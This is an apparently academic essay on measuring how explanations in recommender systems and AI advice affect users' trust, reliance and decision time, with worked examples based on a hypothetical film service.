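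The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. But one placebo explanation was "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", which makes a promise without giving a real reason. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so a fair placebo should avoid such promises.

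With ten people per group, all with a background in IT, Eiband and colleagues only described their results and did not test them statistically. Later experiments have given a mixed picture:

- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that explanations that conflicted with users' expectations could make a system seem less accurate. Bad explanations can therefore do harm, at least if people notice that they are bad.
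- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.
- Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, gave chess players no explanations, placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", or useful explanations of the tactic. They expected placebos to increase satisfaction, but found no significant difference among the three groups.
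- Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that extra text raised reported confidence in judgements about energy forecasts, whatever the text contained. But the judges were language models, so this is not evidence about people's trust.

These studies differ too much to count as repeats of the nutrition experiment. The chess study, for example, measured satisfaction, and its explanations briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed players. The placebo effect on trust in recommenders is plausible but poorly established, so researchers should not assume that empty explanations work as well as real ones, or that they have no effect.

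### High ratings without better decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that people's ratings of a system did not predict how well they performed with its help. A company that chose between two explanations by their ratings could therefore pick the one that led to worse decisions.

In the chess study, players practised with the AI's help, then solved puzzles alone for a score that rewarded speed and few mistakes. Those who had seen useful explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for those who had seen placebo explanations. In the survey, the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the AI had explained its moves. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that most players knew too little about chess to recognise a good explanation.

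Trust ratings can be valid even if they fail to predict performance, because someone may sincerely trust a bad adviser. The finding by Buçinca and colleagues is a reason not to use trust scores as evidence of better decisions, but it does not show that the scores fail to measure trust.

### How scores can change for the wrong reasons

Some people tend to agree with any statement. On the Jian scale, a person who adds one point to every answer raises both her trust score and her distrust score by 1, but her combined score rises by only 0.17 because most of the change cancels out. Separate scores are therefore more affected by this habit, but they make it easier to notice. If explanations raise trust and distrust together, participants may just be agreeing more.

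Participants may also guess the purpose of a study and try to help. In one fact-checking experiment, participants read that the explanations were "intended to help you decide how to interpret the AI prediction" (instructions reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun, 2026). Someone who reads this may feel that a low rating would be unhelpful. Random assignment does not remove the bias if only one group sees explanations, since only that group has this reason to rate generously. Giving everyone the same neutral instructions reduces it.

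Studies with a single trust question are especially vulnerable to participants misreading it. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), a study of film recommendations, measured trust only with the item "I doubt that the system will recommend movies that I will like". The negative wording makes the question less leading, but some people will overlook "doubt".

Suppose everyone in a study disagrees with this statement and should answer 2 on a five-point scale, which researchers reverse to a trust score of 4. If one person in ten misses the word "doubt" and answers 4, that person's score becomes 2 and the average falls to 3.8. This 0.2-point error is about as large as the difference in trust between the two groups in Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler's hotel study. With several items, researchers could spot people who contradict themselves.

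Rewording a questionnaire can also change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the trust questionnaires they use in more than half of publications. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" might remind people of news stories about AI, and "our suggestions" might make them think about the company. Evidence that the original wording works does not necessarily apply to a new version.

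When people compare explanations directly, they may exaggerate small differences. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, the same participants rated explanations that listed only a film's good points and ones that also listed its bad points. Seeing both makes the difference obvious and suggests that it should matter. A subscriber who normally sees only one version might never think about the difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing each of its 800 participants a single explanation.

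Participants often rate their trust in systems that cannot harm them. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but participants in the nutrition study were planning meals for a fictional mother. When people have nothing to lose, they may instead report how competent the system looks, or guess how they would feel if the decision were real. Shymanski and colleagues gave their chess players something to lose by reducing a bonus payment for each mistake. A film study could give participants a stake by asking them to watch the film they choose.

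Even a well-designed trust questionnaire may affect the behaviour researchers want to study. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) investigated whether filling one in changes how much people then rely on an AI. The film service can avoid this problem by recording choices before asking about trust, or by giving the questionnaire to only a random half of each group.

### Trust scores and behaviour

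If a questionnaire measures trust, people with higher scores should tend to rely on the system more. Several recent experiments have tested this, though none involved a recommender.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants looked at data on 15 students and predicted who would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases. They then filled in a trust questionnaire.

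In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and ticked the kinds of information they had based their decision on. Participants could click to see the evidence, and some also saw an explanation written by the AI.

Park and colleagues showed people an AI's judgement of a moral situation along with its reasoning, which sometimes contained a deliberate error. Participants reported whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

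| Study | What researchers compared with trust | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spillner and colleagues | How often people's final answer matched the AI's | 0.25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | How often people changed their answer to match the AI's | 0.25 |
| Warren and colleagues | How often people used the AI's verdict | 0.43 |
| Warren and colleagues | How often people said they used the explanation | 0.26 |
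| Warren and colleagues | How often people said they used the evidence | −0.29 |
| Park and colleagues | How strongly people agreed with the verdict | 0.82 |
| Park and colleagues | Whether people reported an error | −0.45 |

A correlation of 0.25 is weak, so a subscriber's trust score alone predicts very little about her choices. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average trust would also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

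The fact-checking results suggest that people who trust an AI more use its explanations more and check the evidence less. But people reported their own use of explanations and evidence, so these results relate one self-report to another. Only the choice to use the verdict was recorded directly.

Across all participants, Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 between trust and how often people used the verdicts, but within each of their three groups the correlation is negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. The groups barely differed on either measure, so combining them could not produce a clearly positive correlation. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

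The correlation of 0.82 between trust and agreement may mean that the single trust question mostly measured agreement. On the film service, a subscriber might report trust because she already wanted to see the film at the top of her screen. Participants also answered the two questions one after the other on the same seven-point scale, which tends to make answers more alike.

Park and colleagues interpret the negative correlation between trust scores and error reports as a sign that people who trust an AI examine its reasoning less. It could equally mean that people trust the AI less after noticing an error. Average trust fell from 3.23 for sound reasoning to 2.22 for reasoning with invented details, as it should if the scores are valid. When the reasoning left out an important step, only 39% of people reported an error, and average trust fell only to 2.86.

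In the student and fact-checking studies, people reported their trust after making their decisions. Some may have remembered following the AI's advice and concluded that they must trust it. The correlations therefore do not show that trust caused the behaviour.

### Why behaviour cannot replace the questionnaire

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that self-reports are unreliable and easily biased. They instead measured "demonstrated trust" by letting 236 people choose whether to estimate the price of a house themselves or have an AI do it. People shown one kind of explanation, which gave ranges of values that would change the AI's estimate, chose the AI more often than people shown no explanations.

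Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour has not measured it. Behaviour can also change when the attitude does not. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about a house, people in every group chose the AI most of the time, and the effect of explanations disappeared. People may have trusted the AI more, but it is at least as likely that they were less confident in their own estimates.

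Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because it was easier to reach. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A log of these students' choices would suggest that they trusted AI more.

A weak correlation between trust questionnaire scores and behaviour does not prove that the questionnaire is invalid, since convenience, prior preferences and confidence also affect reliance. But accepting this makes the claim that explanations increase trust harder to disprove. If almost any correlation is compatible with a valid score, behaviour provides only a weak test, and the case for the questionnaire depends more on other evidence. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and reliance where possible.

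### Whether higher trust is the right goal

A valid questionnaire could show that explanations increase trust, but that increase might still be bad for users. Scharowski and colleagues argue that explanations should increase trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in those that do not. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) similarly endorses recommender explanations that help users make an informed judgement rather than persuade them to choose the item.

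Trust may be a worthwhile goal in its own right. A new subscriber who trusts nothing on the home screen may never try a recommendation, and so never learn that the recommendations are good. Eiband and colleagues suggest that a recommender could use placebo explanations until it has enough data on a new user to give real ones, but they recognise that companies could also use them to deceive people.

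Raising trust is worthwhile only if the recommendations are good, so researchers need to measure recommendation quality alongside trust, such as how much subscribers like the films they watch. For tasks with right answers, researchers can also calculate how appropriately people rely on the advice.

### How to make a trust score more informative

The simplest improvement is to use a validated questionnaire and change its wording as little as possible. With the Jian scale, this means reporting trust and distrust separately and, if the sample is large enough, checking whether the items still form two groups. Validation with cars and chatbots doesn't guarantee that the scale works for film recommendations, and Scharowski and colleagues say it still needs testing for content recommendation.

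Researchers can also include a deliberately poor recommender. The film service could show some participants films that it had chosen for a different subscriber. Suppose the average trust scores, from 1 to 7, came out as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good recommender | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Poor recommender | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The gap between 4.5 and 3.0 shows that the questionnaire can detect a difference in quality. Without it, a finding that explanations had no effect might only mean that the questionnaire couldn't detect one. In this example, explanations raise trust by 0.4 whether or not the recommender deserves it, which should worry the film service. If they had lowered trust in the poor recommender to 2.6, they would have helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. This test is better suited to a laboratory than to a live service, where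 paying subscribers would get worse recommendations.

A placebo arm is also useful. Its text should match the real explanation in length and position but give no real reason for the recommendation, for example "We are showing you this film because our system selected it for you". If average trust is 4.0 with no explanation, 4.3 with the placebo and 4.4 with the real explanation, most of the gain came from having some text there.

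The placebo arm should not replace the arm without explanations, because placebos can irritate people. If trust is 4.0 without explanations, 3.7 with placebos and 4.0 with real explanations, comparing only the last two groups would suggest that real explanations increase trust by 0.3, even though subscribers trust the service just as much without explanations.

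## What users' choices show about trust

Researchers can record what users choose without asking them anything, which avoids the wording and politeness problems of questionnaires. But an explanation can change what users choose without changing their trust.

### Six behavioural measures

The acceptance rate is the share of recommended items that a user takes up. A subscriber who plays 3 of the 20 films on her home screen has an acceptance rate of 15%. Research on AI advice uses a similar measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which a person's answer matches the system's. Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed used it. Both measures include choices that people would have made anyway, and neither measures whether the choice was good.

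The meaning of acceptance also depends on what users already know. Tintarev and Masthoff discuss a tool that suggested people to add to a social network. Its users already knew these people, so accepting a suggestion probably reflected an informed judgement. A subscriber who accepts an unfamiliar film can judge it by little more than the poster, the description and the explanation, so acceptance mostly measures persuasiveness.

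To exclude choices that people would have made anyway, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the recommendation and again afterwards. They then calculate the switch fraction:

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system / decisions that first differed from the system

If a subscriber's first answer differs from the recommendation for ten films and she switches to the recommendation for four, her switch fraction is 40%. She may have changed some answers only because she had longer to think, so a control group should get a second chance to decide without seeing advice. Asking for a first answer on a live service would also change the experience researchers want to study.

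Switching can also count against a recommender. In a method by Chen and Pu, which Tintarev and Masthoff describe, people use a recommender to pick a product, then look through the whole catalogue and may change their choice. The method treats fewer switches as a sign that the recommender helped more, but it can miss a benefit of explanations. Suppose people pick a poor film without explanations and a good one with them, while the best film is a third one that they find only in the catalogue. Everyone switches in both cases, so the results show no difference.

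Weight of advice measures how far people move towards a number that the system gives them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a subscriber expects to give a film 2 stars out of 5. The service predicts 4 stars, and she raises her estimate to 3. Her weight of advice is 1/2, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the prediction, and 1 would mean she adopted it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction.) The measure is undefined if her first estimate already equals the prediction. She may also move towards any number she sees, whether or not she trusts its source. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013) cites an earlier experiment in which displaying predicted ratings changed the ratings people gave to films.

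Researchers can also record whether people check further information, such as a trailer or a review, before they decide. People do this out of interest as well as distrust. In *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023), 39 people rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted to know more about a film and how much they wanted to watch it. After they read a recommendation written by another person, their average wish to know more rose from 3.57 to 3.92, and their average wish to watch the film from 3.24 to 3.70. A subscriber who opens a film's details page after reading an explanation may therefore be doing so because the explanation made them keener on the film.

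People decide whether to return to a service after trying some of its suggestions, so return visits can reflect disappointments that acceptance rates miss. But subscribers also return because they have paid for the month or because a favourite series has a new episode. Someone who trusts the recommendations may even open the app less often if she quickly finds a film each time. Raees and Papangelis note that studies usually measure single interactions, so researchers know little about how reliance changes over time.

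Finally, a user can delegate the decision, for example by pressing a "play something" button. She does this before she knows which film she will get, so neither its poster nor its explanation can influence her choice. This makes delegation better evidence of trust in the service than accepting a particular film. But she may press the button because she is tired or unsure what she wants.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

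None of these six measures distinguishes following good recommendations from following bad ones. To do so, researchers need to know which recommendations were good. Call a film suitable if the subscriber would like it after watching it. Then:

over-reliance rate = unsuitable films accepted / all unsuitable films recommended

under-reliance rate = suitable films rejected / all suitable films recommended

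Suppose the service recommends ten films to a subscriber, six of which suit her. The table compares her decisions when she sees no explanations, explanations that make every film sound appealing, and explanations that help her judge the films.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Informative explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable films accepted | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
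| Unsuitable films accepted | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Gap between acceptance of suitable and unsuitable films | 17 points | 0 points | 58 points |

Without explanations, the user accepts four of the six suitable films and rejects two of the four unsuitable ones. With persuasive explanations, she accepts all ten films. Her acceptance rate rises from 60% to 100%, but she still makes six good decisions out of ten, and the gap between her acceptance rates for suitable and unsuitable films falls from 17 percentage points to zero.

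With the informative explanations, the user now makes eight good decisions out of ten. Her acceptance rate is still 60%, so a company that looked only at acceptance would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly, counting only decisions that the advice changed for the worse. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives the share of decisions in which the advice led people to change a right answer to a wrong one, out of all decisions in which their first answer differed from the advice.

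Suppose the subscriber answers twice. Her answers from the titles alone match the "no explanations" column, and her answers after seeing the recommendations with persuasive explanations match the next column. She first rejects two suitable and two unsuitable films, then accepts all four. Two of the four changes are for the worse, so her over-reliance is 50% by the appendix's formula. It is 100% by the simpler formula, which also counts the two unsuitable films she wanted from the start. Two papers could therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

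Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies by three views of appropriate reliance:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, considers only whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.
- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, considers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.
- The dominance view, in the other 2, considers whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

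In all four cases below, the service recommends a film and the subscriber watches it, so the log entries are identical. The three views classify the cases differently.

| First answer | Film | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted it | Suitable | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Did not want it | Suitable | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
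| Wanted it | Unsuitable | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Did not want it | Unsuitable | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The dominance view uses "over-reliance" even when following the advice improved the decision, so the term does not always indicate a mistake.

The appropriateness view has two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. The subscriber who ends up accepting everything scores 100% on relative AI reliance, because she corrects both of her mistaken rejections, and 0% on relative self-reliance, because she abandons both of her correct rejections. The ideal is 100% on both, so reporting only relative AI reliance would make her reliance look ideal.

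The appropriateness view best fits the question about explanations because it excludes cases in which the user and the system agreed from the start. But it requires a first answer from the user, given before they see the system's. Twenty of the 22 studies collected this answer, while a live film service normally doesn't have it.

These studies give little reason to expect that explanations alone will improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations citing examples or features had no effect on appropriate reliance. Explanations that set out a logical deduction improved it, as did second opinions and designs that made people think before accepting advice. Almost all the studies used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not apply to people choosing films for themselves.

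### When a good choice depends on taste

No film is the right choice for everyone, so researchers have to rely on each subscriber's own opinion. The service can ask a subscriber what she thought of the films she watched, but it does not know how much she would have liked those she rejected. It therefore cannot calculate the over-reliance or under-reliance rate from its logs.

The service can calculate the share of watched films that a subscriber liked. In the example, this is 67% without explanations, 60% with persuasive ones and 83% with informative ones. But a subscriber who watches only one film in a month and likes it scores 100%, even if she rejected many others that she would have enjoyed.

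Someone with time for one film has to pass over the other 19 on the home screen, and rejecting a suitable film isn't a mistake if she picks a better one. To measure under-reliance, researchers need to ask about each film separately, for example whether she would like it, instead of asking her to choose one.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) proposed a method that avoids the need for a shared right answer. It has three steps:

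1. The user reads an explanation and rates how much she expects to like the item.
2. She tries the item.
3. She rates it again.

A good explanation should leave little difference between the rating a user expects to give a film and the rating they later give it. Someone who expected to give a film 2 out of 7 and then gave it 2 had as accurate an idea of it as someone who expected to give it 6 and did.

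The average difference can be misleading because positive and negative differences cancel out. If a subscriber overrates one film by 3 points and underrates another by 3, her average difference is 0, although she was wrong about both. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the differences without their signs, which gives 3 here.

Bilgic and Mooney also checked the correlation between first and second ratings. This would detect the problem in the example, but the correlation would still be perfect if explanations made people overrate every film by exactly 2 points.

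The average error size counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but users may not consider them equally bad. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people minded overestimates more, particularly for expensive products. A person who overrates a camera may have to live with it for years, while a film takes up only an evening.

### Four studies of personalised explanations

Tintarev and Masthoff used this method to test whether explanations work better when they match a person's interests. They randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of explanation. The baseline gave no features of the item, only information such as whether a film was among the top 100 on IMDb. The general explanation listed features, such as a film's genre and director, that were not selected to match the participant's tastes. The personalised explanation listed the features that mattered most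 to the participant, such as a favourite actor.

The items were chosen at random instead of by a recommender, so participants also judged some that did not suit them. In the first three studies, they read online reviews instead of trying the items. In the fourth, they watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes.

The table compares general and personalised explanations on change in rating, where smaller is better, and satisfaction, where higher is better. Both measures use a scale from 1 to 7.

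| Study | Participants | Change, general | Change, personalised | Satisfaction, general | Satisfaction, personalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films 1 | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films 2 | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three studies, people preferred personalised explanations but judged the items less accurately with them. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only for cameras, so Tintarev and Masthoff's conclusion that personalisation was clearly harmful to effectiveness in most cases is too strong. In the only study in which people tried the items, personalised explanations did slightly better than general ones. The results show that people can like an explanation more without making better judgements, and they do not support the idea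 that personalisation improves effectiveness.

One possible reason is that a favourite actor's name raises hopes that the film disappoints, for example because the actor has only a small part. In the short-film study, many participants did not recognise the names, which may be why they were less satisfied with the personalised explanations than with the general ones.

The short-film study also shows that the average signed difference can be near zero even when individual differences are large, because positive and negative differences cancel out. With general explanations, the average signed difference was only −0.08, but the average size of the differences was 1.78, the largest of the three groups.

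The baseline had the smallest average change in that study (1.09), but this does not make it the best explanation. Participants who saw it had no opinion about 29% of the films, compared with 7% for general explanations and 11% for personalised ones, and the researchers had to leave these cases out of the average. The baseline group also gave many ratings of 4, the middle of the scale. A person who expects a 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while one who expects a 7 can be wrong by 6. The measure therefore favours explanations that leave people undecided, unless researchers also report how many people had no opinion and how the ratings were distributed.

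Explanations more clearly increased the number of films people felt able to judge. Participants had no opinion about 36% of the films when they saw only the titles, but about 16% after they read an explanation.

### Explanations that change choices but not judgement

Researchers can study persuasion more directly by deliberately slanting explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, 129 people first said which of 400 films they had seen and how much they had liked them. A recommender used these answers to rank the films they had not seen. Participants then made 12 choices, each among three unseen films, one ranked high, one in the middle and one low.

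Neutral explanations listed two good and two bad points from reviews. In most of the choices, one of the three films instead had a favourable explanation (more good points than bad) or an unfavourable one (more bad points than good). The table shows how often people chose a film with each type of explanation.

| Recommender's ranking of the film | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
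| High | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Low | 32% | 38% | 21% |

At every rank, favourable explanations increased the share of people who chose the film. People chose a low-ranked film with a favourable explanation about as often (38%) as a high-ranked film with an unfavourable one (37%). Each percentage has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper highlights a rise of almost 19% for low-ranked films, but this is a relative increase. The share rose by 6 percentage points, from 32% to 38%.

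The experiment is strong evidence that explanations can change choices without changing trust. The same people used the same system throughout, and the slant of the explanations varied at random from one choice to the next. Greater trust in the system would not explain why they favoured whichever film had the more flattering text.

This result is weaker evidence that users chose worse films. Nobody watched the films, so the only measure of quality was the recommender's own ranking. Even with neutral explanations, people chose low-ranked films slightly more often than middle-ranked ones, so the ranking may not have reflected their tastes well.

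Explanations can also make a recommendation less appealing. *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* measured how much people wanted to watch a film after seeing its title and poster, again after reading an explanation, and again after reading a page of details. Some explanations, such as those naming a randomly chosen feature of the film, made people less interested in watching it. Others brought people's expectations closer to those they had after reading the details. This suggests that a good explanation can partly replace reading more about a film, but participants never watched the films, so it is unclear whether their final expectations were right. They also read several explanations of each film in a row, and may have found it hard to judge each one separately.

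Sharma and Cosley showed 237 people unfamiliar musicians, each with an explanation such as the name of a friend who liked the musician or the number of friends who did. People rated how likely they were to check out each musician, from 0 to 10, and also tried the items. The average likelihood rating was 2.71 when the explanation gave a close friend's name along with the number of friends, and 2.12 when it gave only the number.

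About five days later, 175 of the participants listened to songs by some of the musicians and rated the songs without seeing the explanations again. Their earlier interest correlated only weakly with how much they liked the music, and the differences between explanations had disappeared. A friend's name had made people more willing to try a musician, but had not helped them predict whether they would enjoy the songs.

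### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory can measure how well people distinguish good items from bad ones separately from how willing they are to accept items in general. Son and Bolton (2025) apply it to recommender explanations in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, aiming to score whether an explanation is true. The explanation "this film has a feature you like" contains two claims, one about the film and one about the user, and either can be false.

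The test of the score used film ratings from a public dataset and had no participants. On the stricter of two versions, explanations that named random features scored 0.53, while those from an advanced method scored 0.97. The score measures how accurate an explanation is, but not whether it helps anyone choose.

Researchers could use the same formulas for users' choices. Let *H* be the share of suitable films that a subscriber accepts and *F* the share of unsuitable ones. If *H* is at least as large as *F*, her ability to distinguish them is:

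*A′* = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / (4*H*(1 − *F*))

This ranges from 0.5, when she cannot tell them apart, to 1, when she makes no mistakes. Her general tendency to accept or reject films is:

*B″* = ((1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) − *HF*) / ((1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) + *HF*)

A negative value means that she leans towards accepting films and a positive value that she leans towards rejecting them. For the ten films in the earlier example, the results are:

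| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Informative explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A′* (ability to distinguish) | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| *B″* (tendency to accept or reject) | −0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |

When she accepts everything, the formula for *A′* divides zero by zero, so *A′* is set to 0.5 by definition. The persuasive explanations raise her tendency to accept to its maximum and leave her unable to tell good films from bad. The informative ones hardly change that tendency but greatly improve her ability to tell the films apart.

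Ten films are too few to give a reliable estimate for one person, so a real study would need to use more films or combine many people's choices. It would also have to find out whether people like the films they reject, for example by paying them to watch a random selection.

### Which choices are evidence of trust

If a subscriber plays a film just after reading its explanation, the explanation may have persuaded her, informed her or increased her trust in the service. The choice alone doesn't show which. An increase in acceptance or switching is therefore evidence that explanations influence choices. If people then like the films less than they expected, that is evidence that the explanations persuaded them against their interests.

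A choice is better evidence of trust if the item's own appeal cannot account for it. Examples are letting the service pick a film and paying for a rental it has picked without first seeing the title, which also puts the subscriber's money at risk. The film service could randomly assign subscribers to see explanations or not for a month, then offer both groups the same "play something" button. If the group that had seen explanations pressed it more often, an explanation of the film itself could not be the reason. The earlier explanations might have raised their trust, or might only have given them a better impression of the catalogue.

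Return visits are weaker evidence of trust, because many other things bring people back. In a randomised experiment, a difference in return visits would still show that the explanations had some effect. But explanations could bring people back by making the service more enjoyable, without making them trust it more.

How much further information users check is useful evidence only if researchers know how good the recommendations were. A subscriber who checks less before watching good recommendations and more before watching bad ones is relying on the service sensibly. If explanations make her check less in both cases, they may have increased her trust, but they have also made her easier to mislead.

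## How decision time is measured and what it shows

A service that logs users' choices usually logs their timing too, so it can calculate decision times without surveying users. The same explanation can appear to speed up or slow down decisions depending on what researchers time and how they average it, even though a time in seconds looks more objective than a trust score.

### When the clock starts and stops

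Suppose a subscriber who sees no explanations looks at ten films for 6 seconds each before she presses play. With explanations, she finds a suitable film sooner, so she looks at six, but for 9 seconds each. Her time per film rises by 50%, while her time for the whole session falls from 60 seconds to 54. Designers who claim that explanations speed up choice usually mean that they shorten the whole session. Many laboratory studies measure time per item, because they show participants one item at a time and ask for a rating.

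When the timer starts also matters, especially if an explanation takes time to appear. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written by a language model. The explanation appeared word by word, with a quarter-second pause before about one word in four, so 80 words took around 5 seconds. The timer started only after the last word appeared.

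The recorded times exclude those 5 seconds, although participants could use them to read the explanation and study the table. For people who saw only the prediction, timing started as soon as it appeared. This method is reasonable for measuring how long people deliberate once they have had a chance to read, but it understates the time explanations take, which matters for a claim about efficiency.

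Asking for two decisions is another way to separate reading and deliberation from the rest of the task. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. The second decision time includes only the time spent on the suggestion and its explanation.

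People may not read an explanation even when it is on the screen. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI agreed with their first choice in this task, so they had little reason to read its explanation closely.

People can also take in different amounts from the same text. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) showed 122 people explanations made of six fixed sentences and varied only their order. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed the way they had organised information in earlier written answers, and 66.0% when it followed another participant's pattern. A short reading time may therefore mean that an explanation was clear or that people skimmed it, and a few comprehension questions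 can help tell which.

Practice also complicates the measurement, because people speed up as they learn a task. Marusich and colleagues gave each participant six practice trials before the 20 that counted. That is enough to learn which button to press, but perhaps not to get used to a new kind of home screen. A subscriber might read every explanation in her first week and ignore them all by her second month, which would eliminate both the extra reading time and any benefit.

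### Idle tabs and other long times

If a subscriber opens the home screen, answers the phone and returns 20 minutes later, the log may show a 20-minute decision. In *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018) dealt with such cases by limiting the times they accepted. Their participants chose hotels for three imaginary travellers. They excluded anyone who spent more than 90 minutes on a task, or less than 60 seconds, which they judged too short to read the traveller's profile and decide. This removed 19 of the 109 people who had finished.

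A 90-minute limit still counts a 20-minute phone call as decision time. A live service can do better by stopping the clock when the app goes into the background. This doesn't help much on a television, where an idle screen may mean that nobody is there or that a family is discussing what to watch.

Marusich and colleagues instead removed any time more than three standard deviations above that person's own average, which excluded 145 of 6,400 trials. This rule allows for some people being slower than others, but it fails when there are few times per person, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. For example, five decisions of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 120 seconds have a mean of 33 seconds and a standard deviation of 48.7, so the 120 is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With ten or fewer times, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

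Removing long decision times can also remove part of the effect. If an explanation makes some people think for two minutes before deciding, excluding those times makes decisions with the explanation look faster than they were. Researchers should therefore choose the exclusion rule before they see the results and report how many decision times it removed from each group.

### Why averages mislead

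The same five times have a mean of 33 seconds, although four of the five decisions took less than half that time. Their median, the middle value, is 12 seconds. If the slowest decision had taken 20 seconds instead of 120, the mean would have been 13 seconds and the median would still have been 12.

Real decision times are skewed in the same way, because they can't fall below zero but some people take very long. In the drop-out study, the second decision took 13.2 seconds on average, with a median of 5.9 seconds. In the hotel study, the mean was 5.2 minutes and the median was 3.6 minutes.

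The geometric mean is a compromise between the two. To calculate it, researchers take the logarithm of each time, average the logarithms and convert the result back to seconds. For the five times, it is 17.7 seconds. It uses every value but gives the 120-second time less weight than the ordinary mean does.

Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. If explanations slow everyone by 20%, a fast reader goes from 5 seconds to 6 and a slow one from 20 to 24. In seconds these effects look different, but on a logarithmic scale both are 0.18. Researchers can then estimate the effect with a model such as:

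log(*time*) = *a* + *b* × *explanation* + *person* + *item* + *error*

Here *explanation* is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 if not. The *person* term accounts for some people being slower in general, and the *item* term accounts for some films being harder to judge. Without these terms, a researcher might treat 20 decisions by one subscriber as decisions by 20 different people, and be far too confident in the result. Explanations multiply decision time by e^*b*.

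Spillner and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the second decisions of 283 people. Highlighting the important facts in the table multiplied decision time by 1.9 compared with no explanation. A bar chart multiplied it by 3.2, and a text with the same information by 4.0 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.9). They tested the chart and the text in a later round than highlighting and no explanation, and with a different AI, which may account for some of the difference.

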